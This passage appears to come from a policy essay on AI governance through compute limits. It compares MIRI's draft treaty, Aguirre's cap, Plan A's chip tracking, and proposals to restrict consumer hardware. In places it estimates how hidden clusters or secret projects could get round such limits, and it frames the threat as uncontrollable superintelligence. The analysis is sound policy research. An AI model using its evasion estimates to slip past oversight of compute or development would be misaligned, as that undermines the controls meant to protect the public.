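| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10²³ | Banned |

The draft treats older models separately because 50 to 100 of them had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. Many are open-weight, so a treaty can't stop people from using them, but it might prevent large modifications. Small modifications would stay legal. For example, the fine-tuning that produced s1 used about 1/2,000 of the computation that would need approval.

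Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take. Scher and colleagues therefore set their proposed ban to start slightly below the 3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model near the state of the art in 2025. They expect models below the limit to be safe if built with 2025 methods, and they wanted some margin in case methods improve.

To enforce these rules, each country would register every cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s and keep it in a facility open to inspectors. Companies could leave large data centres where they are and go on owning them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would own that many. A cluster of that size could reach 10²² operations in a week and 10²⁴ in two years. (The five years given earlier for 10²⁴ assumed more precise arithmetic and less efficient use of the chips.)

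A lower limit would also be harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They already expect trouble enforcing the limit at sixteen chips, and they say it might have to fall to eight.

The draft's most unusual part would restrict research on faster AI chips and on methods that make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The coalition would monitor some of this work and ban the rest. According to Scher and colleagues, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could check on them through interviews and whistleblowers.

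Research on narrow applications such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis and robots for specific tasks would stay legal. The coalition could allow a run above 10²⁴ operations for something like self-driving cars. The protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B would normally need the inspectors' approval, which no law now in force requires, but the protein design tool RFdiffusion3 would not. So the treaty would leave most of the gap in step 1 open, and its list of welcome applications includes drug discovery, the field in which Urbina and Ekins redirected a helpful model towards toxic molecules. The treaty is meant to prevent a superintelligence that nobody can control, and narrow models of this kind don't bring one closer.

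### Why the chip limit would have to shrink

MIRI's case for restricting research starts from much the same worry as step 5. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold per year. A limit on unregistered clusters then has to fall at the same rate to keep the same abilities out of reach:

chips allowed after t years = 16 ÷ 3ᵗ

The limit drops from sixteen H100s to about five after one year, about two after two years and 0.6 after three. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account from 2026, puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer computers. The limit would then equal two to six consumer computers after three years and about one or two after four. If the compute needed fell sixfold per year, the limit would be under half an H100 after two years.

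Scher and colleagues write that if research continued, "widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous", and watching data centres would no longer be enough. They are unsure whether anyone could monitor home computers, and they consider it morally undesirable to try.

The calculation starts from a cluster that Scher and colleagues consider safe and finds when a much smaller one could do the same work, so it does not mean that home computers will be dangerous in three years. If governments left the limit at sixteen chips, then after three years of threefold annual progress an unregistered cluster could train in one year a model that takes about 5 × 10²⁴ operations today. That is half the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a twentieth of what a 2026 frontier model may take. The limit would be much weaker by then, but still useful.

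Steady progress at least gives governments warning. Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden jumps, and cite an estimate that the transformer design alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at the average rate. They also accept that their agreement would fail if an entirely different approach to AI succeeded with far less compute, which is what Byrnes expects. A reader who shares that expectation has good reason to think limits on large training runs will fail, but that reason doesn't depend on Go programs or protein models.

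Lowering the compute thresholds at the same rate would also cover more and more narrow models. After three years, training runs above about 4 × 10²⁰ operations would need approval. That would include RFdiffusion3 and the first version of KataGo, and would just about reach the small network that solves ARC puzzles. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve Go programs, or the coalition would have to keep writing exemptions for them. If limits on research worked, the thresholds could stay where they are, and most narrow models would remain outside the treaty.

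### Whether governments could slow research

A limit on research lacks the main advantage of a limit on chips, because ideas are easy to copy. The US government's failure to restrict RSA encryption is a discouraging precedent.

Scher and colleagues point to nuclear weapons instead. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making them is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person works for a private company. Courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. Nuclear weapons are also easier to restrict than AI, because someone who learns how to make one still needs uranium or plutonium, whereas a sufficiently good AI training method would require only a computer that shops already sell.

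The exemption for narrow research could also weaken the limits, because methods developed under it might help general systems. Some of the methods that sped up KataGo's training, for example, were not specific to Go. An official reviewing the plan for such a project would have to judge whether its methods might also help a general system, and even the researchers may not know. This is the only way that narrow models trained on modest hardware make general systems harder to contain. A rule strict enough to keep every useful idea from reaching general systems would stop much of the harmless research that the draft is meant to protect.

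Imperfect limits on research could still help. If they slowed the yearly fall in the compute needed from threefold to one and a half times, the sixteen-chip limit would take nearly seven years to shrink to a single H100, instead of two and a half. The ban on large runs might itself slow research if new methods depend on large experiments, so partial success is more plausible than the ease of copying ideas suggests.

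### A much higher cap

Other proposals do not restrict research and accept that the limit will not last. *How to not build AGI* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a cap of 10²⁷ operations on the compute that goes into any AI model's output, a thousand times MIRI's limit. The proposal would also limit a running system to 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly what 100,000 H100s can do. Developers would have to report models above 10²⁵ operations.

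Aguirre, of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, set the training cap above every model that existed at the time. It would have allowed the Claude models of 2026 that took under 10²⁶ operations to train. The cap is meant to stop a runaway advance to superintelligence, and Aguirre says it is unlikely to prevent a general system powerful enough to disrupt society. For those systems, Aguirre relies on licensing and legal liability, which would be strictest for developers of systems that are highly capable, general and able to act on their own. Most narrow systems would escape the strictest liability. But in a footnote Aguirre suggests that an expert virology model should probably face tighter rules even if it is narrow and never acts by itself. Such rules would address step 1 more directly than any compute cap.

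Much of the enforcement would happen in the chips themselves. A manufacturer could build them to connect only with approved chips, or to stop working unless someone renewed a licence. Because the supply chain is narrow, governments would need the cooperation of only a few firms.

Aguirre expects the caps to become harder to maintain as hardware and methods improve. He cites a study in which the compute needed for image recognition fell 2.5-fold per year, and writes that if the same held for the most capable systems, a compute limit "would not be a useful one for very long". At MIRI's threefold rate, Aguirre's cap would have to fall to MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ in a little over six years to keep the same abilities out of reach. Aguirre still thinks the delay would be useful, because governments could use it to build the institutions that more detailed rules would need.

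### Publishing the research and watching the chips

AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, published in July 2026, takes a view of research almost opposite to MIRI's. It is a scenario in which a group of forecasters describe what they think governments should do. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race and delay superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Each government can see what the other's companies are doing, and companies gain little by rushing to make discoveries they can't keep secret.

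The plan depends on tracking chips. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's text, describes it in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The two governments would trace existing chips through sales records and move them into data centres that both can inspect. They would then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities step by step, and pause for about ten years at the level of the best human experts. During the pause, AI systems at that level would work on making a superintelligence safe.

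The forecasters expect to find 98.5% of existing chips. They calculate that if a rival hid the rest and used them to build the most dangerous AI it could, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The inspections look affordable. According to a podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox, the initial equipment would cost under $10 billion, and the inspections would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

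Plan A also has a deadline, which is another form of step 4. Alexander writes that agreements between countries that distrust each other become impossible once "academic-grade hardware" is enough to train a dangerous AI, because anyone could be hiding a few machines. He thinks a few cheap measures could delay that point, but preventing it altogether might take authoritarian-seeming controls or a general economic slowdown. The plan is therefore to finish before then, within "a few decades".

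That seems generous. In the forum discussion *introduction for and reactions to plan a*, a reader mentions 4 × 10²⁸ operations as the compute behind a superintelligent system in *AI 2027*, the same group's earlier scenario. The figure comes from fiction, but it is not a low guess, since it is 400 times what a 2026 frontier model may take. In about 11 years at the threefold rate, or about seven at the sixfold rate, a university group with sixteen H100s could train such a system in a single year. The plan has decades only if superintelligence takes far more compute than this or research slows considerably.

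The same reader asked whether the plan allows for a secret project that rushes to build a brain-like system. The answer was that sudden improvements that need far less compute than the frontier seem to be rare. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks one is likely in any given year, but it is less reassuring over the eleven years between 2029 and 2040, because the plan depends on no such discovery happening in that time and would publish it if one did.

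Davidson also worries that the plan piles up "dry tinder", according to a follow-up *Plan A* post on ideas for further work. The world would keep adding chips under the agreement, and if the agreement collapsed, companies could quickly turn all of them to building more powerful AI. Alexander himself thinks collapse is the biggest risk of going slowly, and notes that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. The follow-up post suggests a version of the plan that would limit compute more and algorithms less, which it says would be easier to enforce. That version would also leave companies fewer chips to redirect after a collapse.

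### Whether Anthropic's figures undermine Plan A

On 5 December 2026, backslashN wrote that agreements such as Plan A were threatened by Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Publishing all research is safe only if governments watch every cluster big enough to exploit it. backslashN wrote that the day when unwatched clusters become dangerous seems "quite close, and maybe already here". A user called 2001zhaozhao drew the milder conclusion that secret projects are easier than the forecasters assumed, so the pause can't last as long.

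In reply, Vladimir Nesov roughly estimated that Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's largest models, may have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and that methods discovered since then cut the number needed to about a third. If so, matching it today would still take about 10²⁶ operations.

An H100 at the speed assumed throughout performs about 1.3 × 10²² operations in a year, so a developer needs nearly 8,000 of them to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations within a year. Nobody in the exchange calculated this number. The table shows how it falls as methods improve.

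| Years from now | H100s needed, threefold yearly fall | H100s needed, sixfold yearly fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,900 | 7,900 |
| 1 | 2,600 | 1,300 |
| 2 | 880 | 220 |
| 3 | 290 | 37 |
| 4 | 98 | 6 |
| 5 | 33 | 1 |

Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find a site with about 10,000 H100s. A government might therefore already be able to hide a project of this size, unless sales records gave it away. backslashN has a point here, and it is stronger for the models that took "considerably less" than 10²⁶, because a run of 10²⁵ would need only about 800 chips. But a university group or a criminal gang with sixteen chips would need between three and six years to do the same run.

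The effect on Plan A also depends on whether 2026 frontier models are the systems to worry about. Anthropic sells many of these models to the public, and Plan A is mainly a response to fears about far more capable systems. 2001zhaozhao's reading therefore fits the evidence best. If frontier models take less compute than the forecasters assumed, the hidden project in their scenario reaches its goal sooner and the pause has to be shorter, but a pause is still possible.

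### What the extra years are worth

Anyone who thinks limits only delay dangerous capabilities has to explain how the delay would be used. One answer is that governments can use it to prepare before the danger spreads. The largest developers will normally reach a dangerous capability years before a small group can, so governments can learn what the danger is from a handful of firms they already know.

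Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" in a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The buffer is the period between an ability's first appearance at the frontier and the point when nearly anyone can have it. Permanently restricting access to an ability would require increasingly intrusive controls as it got cheaper, so Toner would rather use the buffer to strengthen society's defenses. Anthropic's early release of Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners followed this approach on a small scale. Compulsory screening of DNA orders would be another good use of the time.

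A strict cap on training can shorten the buffer between when a large company can train a system and when a small group can. Suppose an ability needs 10²⁶ operations with today's methods, and the compute needed falls threefold per year. Without a cap, a large company can train the system now, and a group with sixteen H100s can start a one-year run in 5.7 years. With a ban on runs above 10²⁴ operations, the company has to wait 4.2 years for better methods to bring the run under the limit. If research continues as before, the small group can still start its run after 5.7 years, a year and a half after the company.

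The ban has kept the ability out of the world for four years, but it has also removed most of the warning. Whether that is better depends on the danger. If one uncontrolled system could be fatal, as MIRI believes, four years without the ability are worth more than extra time to study it. If the danger is misuse that people can defend against, the longer warning may be better. Without research limits, a cap delays the small group only to the extent that barring companies from large experiments slows their progress. This is a better argument for MIRI's research limits than the one about home computers, because it applies from the first day of the treaty.

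A buffer can also end early if the company publishes its model's parameters. Plan A would ban new open-weight models after 2030 for this kind of reason. Scher and colleagues want their treaty in force before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards governments would also have to control the running of models, which the researchers expect to be more invasive.

A country that acts alone also gains little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about anyone else, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. These estimates are guesses based on how far companies trail each other today, and the gap could close faster if the leaders' research leaked. They suggest that a national law can delay general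 systems by months, but that a longer delay needs a treaty.

### Regulating companies instead of models

In the 2024 essay *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is changing too quickly for any fixed threshold to work. Newer small models often outperform much larger old ones. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters beat Falcon with 180 billion, which was released the year before. Developers can also improve a model's answers by giving it more time to work on them, which doesn't add to its training compute. If governments use thresholds anyway, Hooker wants the thresholds to change as the field does and to be only one part of a wider measure of risk.

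This is a strong objection to a law that permanently fixes the threshold at 10²⁶. It applies less to MIRI's draft, which would let the head of the coalition's technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the US and Chinese governments both agreed to keep it. But lowering a threshold helps little once the level it needs to be set at is within reach of a home computer. Hooker's evidence supports the view that limits eventually stop working, but it doesn't show that they would fail immediately, since nobody can yet train a frontier model on a small cluster.

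*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, suggests a different target, the companies that build frontier AI. The rules would cover companies whose yearly spending on AI research, or a similar measure, exceeds a threshold of perhaps $1 billion. Such a company would stay covered even if its next model took very little compute, and the rules could also reach systems that it uses only internally. California's SB 53 already combines the two approaches, with heavier duties for frontier model developers that have yearly revenue above $500 million.

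Anthropic's disclosure makes this idea more attractive. A law that applies only above 10²⁶ operations may miss most of what the company released in 2026, but one based on spending would cover all of it. A spending-based law also suits the plan of learning about dangers from the largest developers first. But it has the same weakness as a high threshold for containing general systems, because a group with sixteen H100s spends less than a thousandth of $1 billion on them and would never come to the regulator's attention.

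### Limiting powerful home computers

If training a dangerous system ever fits on consumer hardware, the remaining option is to limit the hardware. Plan A considers this, and Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A's proposal. The rules would at first cover only specialised AI chips, their factories and the data centres that use them, so nobody would need a licence for a laptop.

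The plan calls for stricter measures only if the total computing power of new consumer devices is on course to reach about twice its present level, which would happen in the mid-2030s at current growth. Governments might then limit production with tradable permits, which would act like a tax on powerful machines. They might also require manufacturers to redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI. The concern is that a large number of consumer devices could together train a frontier model. By the plan's estimate, this would take 5 to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. The largest successful training run spread over separate sites has so far reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale.

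Alexander compares the basic rules to those for addictive medicines. Factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and most other people hardly notice. Alexander estimates that the chip industry would go from about average regulation to heavier regulation than 95% of industries. In January 2026, the US government introduced rules that make some chipmakers check who their customers are, and there was little public protest.

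The comparison works well for factories and data centres, which are few and belong to large companies, but less well for personal computers. A tax would preserve privacy, since nobody has to look inside a machine to tax it. But it would fall on people who edit video or play games as well as on anyone training AI, and a determined group could pay it.

Redesigned chips would be a bigger intrusion. Graphics and AI both consist largely of multiplying tables of numbers, so a chip that is bad at one tends to be bad at the other, unless it monitors what its owner is doing. Nvidia tried something similar in 2021, when it made some gaming cards slower at mining cryptocurrency. By 2022 miners had software that restored the full speed. A manufacturer could probably do better with years to prepare and legal backing, but computers people already own would be unaffected.

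Controls strict enough to prevent general training on a gaming card would also heavily restrict narrow AI, since people could no longer use one to train a Sudoku solver or a small protein model. The controls would close the gap in step 1 for models trained on such cards, but only by treating every owner of a fast computer as a suspect. Sastry and colleagues ruled this out for privacy reasons.

Hardware is also improving more slowly than training methods. In the earlier projection at the threefold rate, a group with the budget for sixteen H100s would wait 4.3 years to start training the equivalent of a 2026 frontier model. If hardware stopped improving completely, the wait would grow only to 5.7 years. If methods stopped improving but chips kept getting cheaper, it would be about 18 years. A government that wanted its limit to last would therefore gain far more from slowing research, even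 partly, than from restricting home computers.
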